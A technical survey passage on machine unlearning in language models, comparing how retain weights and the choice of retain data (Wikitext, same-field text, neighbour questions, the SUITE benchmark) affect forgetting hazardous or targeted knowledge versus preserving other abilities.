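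When applied to the whole gradient, both rules can miss conflicts in individual parameters. If g_f is (−3, 4) and g_r is (1, 1), the dot product is positive, even though the gradients have opposite signs for the first parameter. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) instead uses a per-parameter version of PCGrad and a new method called SAGO, which filters the forget and retain signals element by element so that they don't conflict. On WMDP and RWKU, SAGO kept substantially more of the model's other abilities at a similar level of forgetting. It needs extra computation and memory to handle two separate gradients.

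Wang and colleagues measured GRU's gains on several benchmarks. All the objectives in the table already include a retain loss. "NPO" stands for negative preference optimization. The MUSE score ranges from 0 to 100, and the others range from 0 to 1.

| Retention score | Objective | Before unlearning | Without GRU | With GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forgetting 5% | Gradient difference | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
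| TOFU, forgetting 10% | Gradient difference | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| TOFU, forgetting 10% | NPO + next-token loss | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MMLU, after forgetting WMDP topics | Gradient difference | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| MMLU, after forgetting WMDP topics | NPO + next-token loss | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| MMLU, after forgetting WMDP topics | RMU, retain weight 100 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MUSE | NPO + next-token loss | 69.4 | 23.6 | 30.7 |

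Forgetting stayed about the same or improved in these runs. The gains in retention were mostly modest, and several models remained badly damaged. Wang and colleagues tuned GRU's two settings but don't report tuning the retain weight in the methods they compared it with. The table therefore doesn't show how much GRU would gain over a well-tuned fixed weight.

The GRU paper also compares forgetting at equal retention by blending each unlearned model with the original until the blend keeps 95% of the original's general usefulness. In a small model that had to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, GRU improved the forgetting score of negative preference optimization from −25.0 to −14.0. The scale is logarithmic, and a score of 0 matches a model retrained without those authors. Comparing at equal retention is fairer, but the version without GRU had no retain loss in this test, so some of the gain may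 come from GRU's use of retain data.

### Treating retention as a constraint

A developer may find it easier to choose an acceptable retain loss than a weight. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to find the weight. They split the retain data into adjacent examples, which closely resemble the forget set, and remote examples, which don't. In the first stage, they raise the forget loss while trying to keep the loss on remote examples at its original value.

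It does this with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. Let d be the current retain loss minus its original value. The training objective is

−(forget-set loss) + m·d + (μ/2)·d²

The multiplier m starts at zero, and Cheng and colleagues set the constant μ to 10. After each step, the algorithm adds μ·d to m. The effective retain weight is m + μ·d, the number that multiplies the retain gradient.

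If the retain loss stays 0.2 above its original value for three steps, the effective weight is 2, then 4, then 6. The multiplier adds up past violations, so the weight keeps rising until the retain loss returns to its original value. If the loss falls below that value, the weight drops. A fixed weight, by contrast, can leave the retain loss permanently too high.

The second stage restores performance on the adjacent examples. It follows their gradient after removing the components along the gradients for the forget set and the remote examples, so both of those losses stay the same to a first approximation. Cheng and colleagues found that holding the average forget loss steady wasn't enough, because the model could relearn some forgotten examples while its loss on others rose. They added a penalty for changing the distribution of losses across the forget set.

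The method was tested on classifiers, not on models that generate text. In one experiment, an image model that sorted pictures into 20 broad classes had to forget aquarium fish, one of five kinds of image in the "fish" class. The other four kinds were the adjacent examples. Test accuracy on them was 80.0% before unlearning, 78.2% after unlearning with this method, and 54.8% after unlearning with SCRUB, which raises the forget loss and lowers the retain loss using fixed coefficients. The advantage disappeared when the task was repeated with a vision transformer. Accuracy on adjacent examples was then 89.5% with this method and 89.6% with SCRUB, though this method forgot slightly more.

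Cheng and colleagues accept that a carefully tuned fixed weight could in principle match the first stage, but they claim that the first stage is easier to tune. Their results support this to some extent, since changing μ from 5 to 20 moved accuracy on adjacent test images by less than half a point.

### Balancing gradient sizes

JensUn++, the unlearning method from Peleg and colleagues, changes the forget weight during training because no fixed weight suits both the early and late periods. They observed that the forget gradient dominates early, when the model still matches its frozen copy on the retain set. Later, the forget loss shrinks and the retain gradient dominates.

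At each step, JensUn++ computes the gradient of each loss with respect to the logits and multiplies the forget loss by

‖g_r‖ / (‖g_f‖ + 0.00001)

where g_f and g_r now stand for the logit gradients. If their lengths are 2 and 0.01, the factor is about 0.005, which slows forgetting until the model has drifted further on the retain set. If they are 0.01 and 0.1 later on, the factor is about 10. The two gradients end up nearly equal in length, and the fixed weights λ_f and λ_r then set the balance between them. JensUn++ applies the factor only when both losses exceed 0.00001. Without that condition, training couldn't begin, because the retain gradient is zero at the first step. Using logits also keeps the cost low, since the method needs no extra backward passes through the model.

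This is almost the opposite of the RR schedule, which gives the forget loss extra weight early on. The two methods use different losses, so both choices could be right.

Peleg and colleagues compared JensUn++ with methods whose learning rates and loss weights they had tuned on one topic. They made two 3-billion-parameter models forget four topics in sequence. In the table, the forget score is the percentage of target facts that the model still revealed under at least one phrasing, so lower is better. The retain score is the percentage of other questions the model answered correctly. JensUn is the earlier version of JensUn++, and PDU is a constrained method that adjusts its multiplier during training.

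| Method | Llama: forget / retain | Ministral: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.0 / 53.2 | 88.0 / 53.1 |
| Gradient difference | 38.0 / 47.4 | 6.0 / 39.9 |
| PDU | 33.0 / 51.8 | 15.0 / 42.2 |
| JensUn | 14.0 / 50.0 | 4.0 / 47.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 / 51.6 | 3.0 / 50.1 |

JensUn++ retained 1.6 points more than JensUn on Llama and 2.2 points more on Ministral, while also forgetting more. Not all of these gains come from the weighting, because JensUn++ also trains the model to give a proper refusal, puts more weight on the first token of each answer, and trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to answer. PDU retained slightly more than JensUn++ on Llama but nearly 8 points less on Ministral.

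### What the weight can't protect

Changing the retain weight changes the length of the retain gradient but not its direction. In the two-parameter example, where g_f is (−3, 4) and g_r is (1, 0), the retain gradient is zero for the second parameter, so no retain weight can reduce the 4 in the forget gradient. If the model also uses that parameter to read computer code, and no retain example involves code, a weight of 1,200 protects that skill no better than a weight of 1. JensUn++ can shrink the whole forget gradient, but this slows forgetting in the same proportion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRU depends critically on the quality of the retain data.

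In one run of Cheng and colleagues' fish experiment, the first stage constrained only the remote images. The multiplier kept training accuracy on those images at 100%, but accuracy on the other four kinds of fish fell from 100% to 0.1%. In a second run, which added those fish to the constraint, accuracy on them was 98.3%, although the model still recognised 7.1% of the aquarium fish it was meant to forget. The two runs used the same rule for setting the weight and differed only in their retain data.

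## General text or text from the forgotten field

A developer who wants a model to forget hazardous virology can fill the retain set with ordinary biology, which is close to the forgotten material, or with general text such as encyclopaedia articles. Research on WMDP mostly uses general text, following Li and colleagues (2024).

### The Wikitext decision

Li and colleagues began by building retain sets from the forgotten fields. For biology, the forget set contained the PubMed papers behind the WMDP questions. The retain set sampled other papers from general biology, using a keyword filter to exclude hazardous topics. For cybersecurity, both sets came from GitHub. A language model rated each candidate passage for the forget set from 0 to 10 for offensive cybersecurity content, and only passages rated 9 or 10 went in. The search terms for the retain set were ordinary computing topics such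 as databases, operating systems and web development.

In the end they trained with Wikitext instead of either retain set, because their method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. They attributed this to similar text making the model relearn what it had just lost. They released the unused sets for other researchers.

Wikitext was still a common choice in 2025. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) and *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) both use it with WMDP's biology forget set, on the presumption that Wikitext's content is unrelated to that set.

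### Subject scores behind the average

The first version of the WMDP paper tested CUT, the predecessor of RMU, with Wikitext as the retain set. It used Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, open-weight chat models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. All scores below are percentages except those for MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade conversation.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
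|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

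Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell only slightly, even though its virology score fell 29.5 points to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing (25%). MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counts equally, the virology drop lowers the average by only about 0.5 points, and the drop in computer security lowers it by another 0.2. Yi-34B lost more in computer security, falling from 59 points above guessing to 21 points above.

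In both models, performance fell much less on college biology than on virology, so the damage was concentrated near the forgotten material. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the retain set, because Wikitext does not specify exactly which knowledge CUT should keep. The forget set contains specialist papers on viruses, and little in Wikitext indicates that introductory virology should be kept.

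Li and colleagues used a retain weight of 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for Yi-34B, and the two models' hidden states may also differ in scale. The larger losses in Yi-34B therefore don't necessarily mean that large models are more fragile.

RMU reduced some of these losses. In the later version of the paper, Yi-34B lost 0.06 points on MT-Bench instead of 0.54, and 2.0 points on MMLU instead of 3.9. Li and colleagues found that RMU still removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security from Zephyr.

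Using CUT to make Zephyr forget other academic subjects had a similar effect. Forgetting international and professional law lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3 to 32.4. But forgetting physics hardly affected its mathematics score, which went from 34.6 to 33.5.

### The argument for dissimilar retain text

The relearning explanation amounts to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

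1. Hazardous text and harmless text from the same field activate many of the same internal features.
2. A retain loss on the harmless text keeps those features in place, or restores them after they change, and this preserves the hazardous knowledge too.
3. Retain text that resembles the forget set therefore weakens forgetting.

There is good evidence that hazardous and ordinary text share features. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) recorded the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hazardous biology and on ordinary web text about biology. It then computed the principal components of the activations on the hazardous text, the directions along which those activations vary most. The top 50 components also accounted for 36.4% of the variance on the ordinary text. When translated into vocabulary, the top components corresponded to words like "virus", "RNA" and "the". Components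 that accounted for little variance responded to specialised content, such as a particular virus strain.

Both kinds of text varied along the shared directions, but by different amounts. The hazardous text varied roughly four times as much as the ordinary text along the top components and about 1.3 times as much along the bottom ones.

Whether a retain loss restores hazardous knowledge depends partly on its target. With a next-token loss, the model can relearn forgotten facts and learn new ones. KL divergence and hidden-state distance only pull the model back towards its frozen copy, which still has the hazardous knowledge. CUT and RMU use a hidden-state distance, so "relearning" is a slightly misleading name for what might happen in those methods. The retain loss would undo changes to shared features, but the model would not learn the content of the retain text.

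Most of the evidence on restoration comes from a different situation, in which researchers fine-tune a model after unlearning. Li and colleagues did this with a model that had unlearned cybersecurity, and its WMDP score recovered. But they describe the fine-tuning text as the retain corpus in one place and as the forget set in another, and only the retain corpus would support their argument.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured which changes fine-tuning reverses. They unlearned with gradient ascent and then fine-tuned the model on part of the forget set. Along the top principal components, this often undid more than 90% of the change, while the minor components recovered much less. Their analysis, which treats training as approximately linear, gives the fraction recovered along component k after T steps as

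1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. If c·σ_k² is 0.5, ten steps recover 99% of the change. If it is 0.005, ten steps recover 5%. The formula assumes that the new training text has the same main directions as the forget set. Ordinary text from the same field probably comes closer to this than Wikitext does.

Sharing a topic with the forgotten text may matter less than earlier results suggest. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which training on related text had restored more forgotten knowledge than training on unrelated text. The datasets differed in size, so a single pass gave some of them more training steps. When every dataset had the same step limit, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For a model that had forgotten Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum" filler restored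 about as much as text about the character. Their experiments on TOFU suggest that similar sentence form is a stronger cause of relearning than shared topic.

All these experiments remove the forget loss before fine-tuning begins, but during unlearning the forget loss is still active. The experiments therefore show which changes are easy to reverse, but they don't show how much a given retain set will weaken forgetting.

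The two premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer computes one output from two features, a general virology feature and a specialised one. Hazardous virology text activates the general feature at strength 1 and the specialised feature at 0.5. Textbook virology activates only the general feature, and encyclopaedia prose activates neither. The forget loss is designed to shift the output on hazardous text by 10.

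When the retain set is encyclopaedia prose, gradient descent changes the two weights in proportion to their features' activations. Changes of 8 and 4 reach the target of 10, since 8 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 10. They also cause an unintended shift of 8 in the output on textbook virology.

With textbook virology as the retain set and a large retain weight, the weight on the general feature must stay almost fixed, so the weight on the specialised feature must change by about 20. The model forgets just as much and keeps its knowledge of textbook virology, but the total change to the weights is more than twice as large. If the specialised feature has a strength of only 0.05, the required change is about 200, and a short training run might stop long before reaching it. Overlap can therefore slow forgetting, but it makes forgetting impossible only when the hazardous text has no distinguishing feature.

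### Wikitext and same-field text compared

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, compared the two kinds of retain text on Zephyr-7B. In one condition the retain set came from Wikitext, and in the other it came from the same field as the forget set. The same-field sets had considerable word overlap:

| Field | Single words in common | Two-word sequences in common |
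|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20.8% | 5.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 27.5% | 12.3% |

Chen and colleagues take these figures from *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024). They give no equivalent figures for Wikitext, and word overlap is only a rough guide to shared features.

They tested three methods, all of which use RMU's squared hidden-state distance as the retain loss. Adaptive RMU, which the 2024 paper introduced, sets the length of the random target in proportion to the length of the original hidden state. SRMU (Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is Chen and colleagues' own method. It compares the average activation of each dimension on the forget set, v_f, with its average on the retain set, v_r. In its best-performing form, it gives the dimension an importance of

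log(1 + v_f / v_r)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. After rescaling, the importance determines how far that dimension's target lies from zero, and a random sign determines the direction. Dimensions that are much more active on forget text therefore get the most distant targets.

The table gives the average score on WMDP biology and cybersecurity, where lower is better, followed by MMLU.

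| Method | Wikitext: WMDP / MMLU | Same-field text: WMDP / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 54.7 / 58.5 | 54.7 / 58.5 |
| RMU | 28.4 / 56.9 | 44.8 / 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 / 55.0 | 43.5 / 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 / 57.1 | 37.7 / 52.5 |

For every method, using same-field text as the retain set instead of Wikitext removed less of the targeted knowledge and did more damage to general performance. RMU lowered the WMDP score by 26.3 points and the MMLU score by 1.6 with Wikitext, but by 9.9 and 6.6 with same-field text.

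Overlap is a plausible reason for the weaker forgetting, but it doesn't obviously explain the lower MMLU scores. Those probably fell because biology papers and computing pages exercise little of what a model needs to answer history or law questions. The experiment changed both the retain set's similarity to the forget set and its range of subjects. A retain set that combined Wikitext with same-field text would help separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one. They also report only the overall MMLU score, so we can't tell whether same-field text protected virology performance, which was the main reason to use it.

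They conclude that RMU's failure in the same-field condition is structural and not a matter of tuning. Their search varied the size of the perturbation but kept the retain weight at 1,200. That weight may be too high for retain text that shares so many features with the forget set, so the conclusion seems premature.

SRMU's results suggest that targeting features specific to the forget set helps. In the same-field condition, SRMU forgot roughly 7 points more than RMU and scored slightly higher on MMLU. With Wikitext, removing the importance weights lowered the WMDP score by another 2 points but also lowered the MMLU score by more than 5.

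Xiao and colleagues also used same-field web text as the retain set, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but RMU failed in the opposite way, by removing too much. It cut the WMDP biology score from 64.0 to 26.7, which is almost complete forgetting, but also cut MMLU from 65.1 to 45.5. The drops were smaller for cybersecurity, where WMDP fell from 57.6 to 28.7 and MMLU from 65.1 to 52.8.

They then combined RMU with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, which removes the dominant components from each gradient before updating the weights. MMLU was then 63.7 after forgetting biology and 64.1 after forgetting cybersecurity, while the WMDP scores stayed about the same as before, at 27.9 and 28.0. The retain text came from the same fields in all these runs, so a model can forget thoroughly even when the retain set resembles the forget set, provided the method avoids the directions the two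 sets share.

### Matching each retain set to its forget set

Sondej and colleagues took the opposite approach to Li and colleagues, matching every retain set to its forget set as closely as they could.

| What the model should lose | Retain set |
|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1,000 web documents about biology |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 1,000 web documents about computer science and technology |
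| Facts about ten well-known people | 658 passages about ten other well-known people |
| Encouragement of animal abuse | 371 harmless rewrites of the forget examples, with "torture" changed to "nurture", for instance |
| Sycophancy | Impartial replies to the same 250 prompts |

RepSelect first computes the weight gradient on the whole forget set. It then damps up to 512 of the strongest directions in that gradient, because the forget set tends to share these with other text, and makes a single update with what remains. In the main experiments, RepSelect doesn't train on the retain set. The retain sets are for the five methods it is compared with, including gradient difference, negative preference optimization and RMU.

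Although the retain sets were matched, general text limited every method, because training had to stop once the KL divergence from the original model exceeded 0.01 on 128 Wikitext passages. Under that limit, RepSelect did far better than the other methods after a relearning attack, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on similar harmful text.

The results before the attack are more relevant to the choice of retain data. On hazardous biology, negative preference optimization and RMU barely reduced the probability of the correct answers before reaching the limit. On animal abuse, the competing methods caused roughly as much forgetting as RepSelect, though the attack later reversed this.

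The form of the retain data may explain the difference. A harmless rewrite keeps the topic, grammar and tone of the original, so the forget and retain losses differ mainly on the harmful concept. A web page about cell biology does not isolate a hazardous virology fact in this way. This is a guess, because no runs used Wikitext as the retain set, and the strict limit on KL divergence may have stopped some methods early.

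A follow-up experiment gives more direct evidence that matched data can help. Sondej and colleagues found the directions to damp from the retain set instead of the forget set, and damped them more strongly. When they compared the two sources at the same strength, the retain set worked better for the well-known people, animal abuse and sycophancy on all three models. On one model, the probability of a correct answer about the well-known people after the relearning attack was 23.8% with the retain set and 37.5% with the forget set. For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the results differed by at most 0.8 points.

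This experiment used the matched text only to find which directions matter for harmless material. It never trained the model on that text, which avoids the risk of relearning.

Matched data therefore seems most useful when each harmless example differs from a harmful one mainly in what should be removed, or when a method uses the data to find directions that unlearning should leave unchanged. It is more likely to weaken forgetting when only faint features distinguish hazardous text from harmless text and the forget loss moves the whole hidden state, as in RMU. Using matched data in place of general text also leaves knowledge of other subjects unprotected. However, developers can combine several kinds of retain data. *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, for example, keeps Wikitext and adds a separate loss on worked mathematical reasoning to preserve the model's ability to reason.

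### Text that belongs in both sets

Some text could reasonably go in either the forget set or the retain set, such as a paper on viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes into cells. Viral vectors are the subject of 345 of the 1,520 biology questions in the first version of WMDP. Li and colleagues included them as an emerging risk, but noted that the same research has major benefits for gene therapy.

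If the same passage ends up in both sets, the result depends on the retain loss. In RMU, the hidden state h that minimises the combined loss for that passage is

h = (c·u + λ·h_0) / (1 + λ)

where c·u is the random target and h_0 is the original hidden state. With λ = 1,200, the hidden state moves only 1/1,201 of the way to the target, so the model effectively keeps the passage. With λ = 1, it moves halfway.

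In gradient difference with λ = 1, the forget and retain losses on a passage that appears in both sets cancel exactly, so the passage has no effect on training. With a larger λ, the model would learn the passage better than before.

Gradient ascent with KL retention behaves differently. With λ = 1, the gradient with respect to the logits is

(e − p_θ) + (p_θ − p_0) = e − p_0

where p_0 and p_θ are the original and current predictions and e marks the correct token. This gradient stays the same however far the model has moved, so the probability of the correct token keeps falling and the retain loss never stops it. With λ = 2, a correct token that started at 0.7 would settle at 0.4. These calculations treat the passage in isolation, but they show why the relearning argument doesn't apply equally to every retain loss. The same overlap can block forgetting under RMU and fail to protect anything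 under KL.

The usual way to avoid this conflict is to leave ambiguous text out of the retain set. The unused biology retain set excluded papers that matched the hazardous topics, and none of the search terms for the cybersecurity retain set included security. Those sets might therefore have done little for virology and computer security, the two subjects that degraded most when Wikitext was the retain set. They would have protected the wider fields, but college biology had degraded fairly little without them.

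Another option is to remove harmless material from the forget set. If the set contains whole research papers, the forget loss also disrupts the model on the ordinary biology in them. For WMDP, Sondej and colleagues instead used three short sentences per test question, each restating only the hazardous fact. They observed that leaving out the surrounding text greatly reduced the disruption to other abilities, but they give no figures.

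Neither option works when attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. Li and colleagues consider this a particular problem in cybersecurity, where most knowledge has both uses. They decided against unlearning chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. For dual-use knowledge, they suggest that developers give ordinary users the unlearned model and let approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, use the original.

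## Neighbouring facts, sentence forms and shared words

A forget set about one person or event is much narrower than one about virology. To make a model forget the Challenger disaster, for instance, a developer has to remove the fact that the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff but keep the year of its first flight. General text such as Wikitext rarely contains facts that close to the target, so developers often also train on a neighbour set, whose examples resemble the forget set in topic, sentence form or wording.

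### Four kinds of neighbour

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a dataset for making models forget particular events and details of people's lives. One of its forget questions is how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The table lists four neighbours of that question, adapted from SUITE.

| Kind of neighbour | What it shares with the forget question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly linked fact | The same shuttle | In what year did the Challenger first fly? |
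| Similar entity | The same kind of subject | In what year did the shuttle Columbia first fly? |
| Same form | The sentence pattern | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 metres? |
| Shared word | The word "Challenger" | How deep is Challenger Deep, the lowest point of the ocean floor? |

The direct questions about the disaster all name the Challenger and concern a space shuttle, and some ask for a number of seconds. A model can lower the forget loss by changing its response to any of these features. A retain question that has one of the features but isn't about the disaster raises the retain loss if the model changes its response to that feature alone. The kinds of retain question overlap, since the one about the Challenger's first flight both concerns the shuttle and contains the word "Challenger".

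Researchers define linked facts differently. Chang and Lee count a person as linked to the target only if their Wikipedia pages link to each other. Bushipaka and colleagues accept one-way links. They object that requiring links in both directions would leave out Florence as a neighbour of Benedetto Varchi, because his page links to the city's page but that page doesn't link back.

### Do questions of the same form suffer most?

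Before 2025, most neighbour sets contained linked or similar entities. Chang and Lee added questions that share only their form with the forget set, and built them as follows:

1. GPT-4o replaced names, dates, organisations, titles and awards in each forget question with a placeholder, turning "When was J. K. Rowling born?" into "When was {X} born?"
2. For each pair of masked questions, they computed a similarity of 1 − d/n. Here d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one question into the other, and n is the length of the longer one.
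3. They grouped forget questions with a similarity of at least 0.75 and kept groups of three or more.
4. They filled the placeholders with names that appeared in none of the other sets.
5. They kept a new question only if the model answered it correctly before unlearning.

The measure compares spelling, not grammar. "When was {X} born?" and "Where was {X} born?" differ by two character edits, and the longer question has 19 characters, so their similarity is 0.89 even though one is about a date and the other about a place.

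The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 150 questions about ten well-known people. The neighbour sets contained 182 questions about linked people, 150 about people in the same profession and 212 with the same form as the forget questions. To separate topic from form, the first two sets included only questions with a similarity of 0.4 or less to the forget set. A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and the 1% TOFU task, which has no set of linked people.

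The table shows how much each retention score fell, as a percentage of its value before unlearning. The score combines word overlap, answer probability, similarity to the model's earlier answers and factual agreement with the correct answer. None of these runs used a retain loss.

| Forget loss | Linked people | Same profession | Same form | TOFU: other authors | TOFU: same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
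| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 | 42 | 35 |
| Negative preference optimization | 43 | 43 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| Direct preference optimization | 76 | 70 | 82 | 55 | 42 |
| Training on "I don't know" replies | 72 | 74 | 77 | 71 | 64 |

For questions about real people, scores fell most on those of the same form under every method, by margins of 3.5 to 12.5 percentage points. Chang and Lee report the same pattern on TOFU, but the scores in their appendix don't support it. With three methods, scores fell less on questions of the same form than on questions about other authors, and with the fourth they fell about equally. Each TOFU neighbour set had only 34 questions, so that experiment is weak evidence either way.

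They also tested whether the effect holds when questions are reworded. After gradient ascent, scores on paraphrases of the same-form questions fell 56%, from 0.702 to 0.310, while scores on paraphrases of differently formed questions fell 49%, from 0.617 to 0.313. The two groups ended at nearly the same score, so the difference in percentage loss comes almost entirely from their starting scores.

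Another test used questions of the same form about different subjects. After training on "I don't know" replies, the model's score fell by 77% on questions about people and by 86% to 91% on those about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. If the damage came mainly from closeness to the forgotten people, scores on questions about people should have fallen most. This is better evidence that form matters, though the same table lists identical scores for gradient ascent and negative preference optimization in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error.

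### Training on each neighbour set

Chang and Lee used each of the three sets in turn as the retain set and tested the model on all three, because the set on which scores drop most isn't necessarily the best one to train on. The table shows their scores averaged over the four forget losses and, where there was a retain set, over the next-token and KL retain losses.

| Retain set in training | Score on linked people | Score on same profession | Score on same form |
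|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| No retain set | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Same profession | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Linked people | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Same form | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Training on questions of the same form gave the best average in every column. The paper describes no separate test questions for this experiment, so the score of 0.37 may partly reflect memorised answers. The other two scores in that row are more informative because the model hadn't trained on those sets. They exceed the scores from training on linked people by only about 0.01 and 0.03. The same-form set was also the largest of the three.

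More surprisingly, the other retain sets helped little. Training on people in the same profession was hardly better than using no retain set, even when the test covered people in that profession. Chang and Lee kept the amount of forgetting similar across runs, so the runs with a retain set may have needed more training. Even with the best retain set, the models lost more than half of their original score.

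### Linked facts compared with similar people

Bushipaka and colleagues compared a retain set of linked facts with one about people in the same profession. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to name six similar people per target, and used five for the retain set and the sixth for testing. The linked set was about a third as large as the same-profession set, and both conditions also included general-knowledge questions. A balanced condition used all the linked questions and an equal number about similar people.

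All runs used cyclic sampling. The table gives the forgetting score first and the retention score second, and higher is better for both. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.30 on forgetting and 0.73 on retention.

| Forget loss | Linked facts | Same profession | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.97 / 0.55 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.79 |
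| Negative preference optimization | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.74 |

The paper recommends a diverse retain set, but the balanced set had the best retention only with direct preference optimization, by a margin of 0.02. With the other two losses, the same-profession set had better retention. Cyclic sampling from the entire pool of retain questions gave almost the same retention scores as the same-profession set alone.

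Retain set size may explain much of this. The same-profession condition had more than twice as many retain questions as the linked condition, and balancing discarded most of the questions about similar people. The test also combined linked facts, similar people and general knowledge into one retention score, so it can't show whether linked questions protected linked facts, which would be the main reason to include them.

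Gradient difference was especially sensitive to the choice of retain set. When the set contained only linked facts, its retention score was below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 forgotten people. Scores for the two preference-based losses varied much less.

Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, tested whether adding data about linked people improves on general retain data alone. For each famous person to forget, they selected ten frequently viewed Wikipedia pages about other people that linked to and from that person's page. GPT-4o turned the pages into question-answer pairs, about 650 per person. They combined these with 50,000 general instructions and responses to form the full retain set. Leaving out the linked people made retention significantly worse, while forgetting and general benchmark scores stayed about the same, on average across five unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter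 Llama model.

Part of that advantage probably came from how the test was made. Choi and colleagues split one collection of questions into training and test sets, so the test questions probably covered many of the same people as the training questions. The general instructions had no such connection to the test.

In a later comparison, *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit. They repeatedly asked a model about the person it had to forget, recorded what it mentioned, and used those associations to generate questions about neighbours, such as one about Ed Sheeran when the target was Taylor Swift. They then replaced this neighbour set with Wikipedia data and measured retention on neighbour questions from RWKU, a separate benchmark.

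With gradient ascent and a next-token retain loss, the neighbour score was 0.584 with the generated neighbour set and 0.564 with Wikipedia data. With KL retention, the scores were 0.616 and 0.603. The score before unlearning was 0.690, so with either retain loss, the generated neighbour set prevented only about 15% of the drop seen with Wikipedia data. Forgetting was almost unchanged.

### Graded distance in SUITE

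SUITE covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, Peleg and colleagues chose 25 facts for the model to forget. They test each fact with direct questions, reversed questions ("Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?") and indirect questions that don't name the topic. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model does not reveal it under any phrasing of these questions.

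The retain questions about related topics fall into 16 tiers, from 0 (closest to the target) to 15. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 contains other facts about the shuttle, and higher tiers cover increasingly distant subjects. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the tiers and people checked them. The tiers reflect judgements about how closely the topics are related, which may not match how closely the model being edited connects the facts.

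| Retain questions | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 0–10 | Half | The other half |
| Tiers 11–15 | None | All |
| Same form | Half | The other half |
| Shared word | Half | The other half |
| General knowledge | A third | The other two thirds |

To measure the effect of this training data, Peleg and colleagues also built a dataset that imitates an older benchmark. Its forget set has only direct questions, and its retain set has only questions from tiers 1 to 5. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and ran the full SUITE test on both resulting models. The table gives the percentage of facts each model still revealed, followed by its average accuracy on the retain questions. JensUn and JensUn++ match the frozen model's output distribution on retain text.

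| Method | Older-style data: revealed / retained | SUITE data: revealed / retained |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 / 51.1 | 100 / 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 16 / 23.8 | 4 / 45.2 |
| Negative preference optimization | 96 / 40.8 | 12 / 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 / 39.5 | 36 / 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 / 46.9 | 100 / 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 / 45.7 | 0 / 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 / 47.1 | 0 / 50.5 |

Gradient difference improved most. With the older-style data, its accuracy fell from 44% to zero on tier 0, from 36% to 6% on questions of the same form, from 70% to 42% on questions with a shared word, and from 86% to 64% on general knowledge. The older-style retain set contained none of these four kinds of question.

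The recovery from 23.8 to 45.2 can't be attributed to the data alone, because the training settings also changed. The SUITE run used a tenth of the learning rate and twice the retain weight relative to the forget weight. In another SUITE run with equal weights, retention was 41.4, so the extra weight accounts for about 4 points. No run combined the SUITE data with the old learning rate, so the cause of the other 18 points is uncertain.

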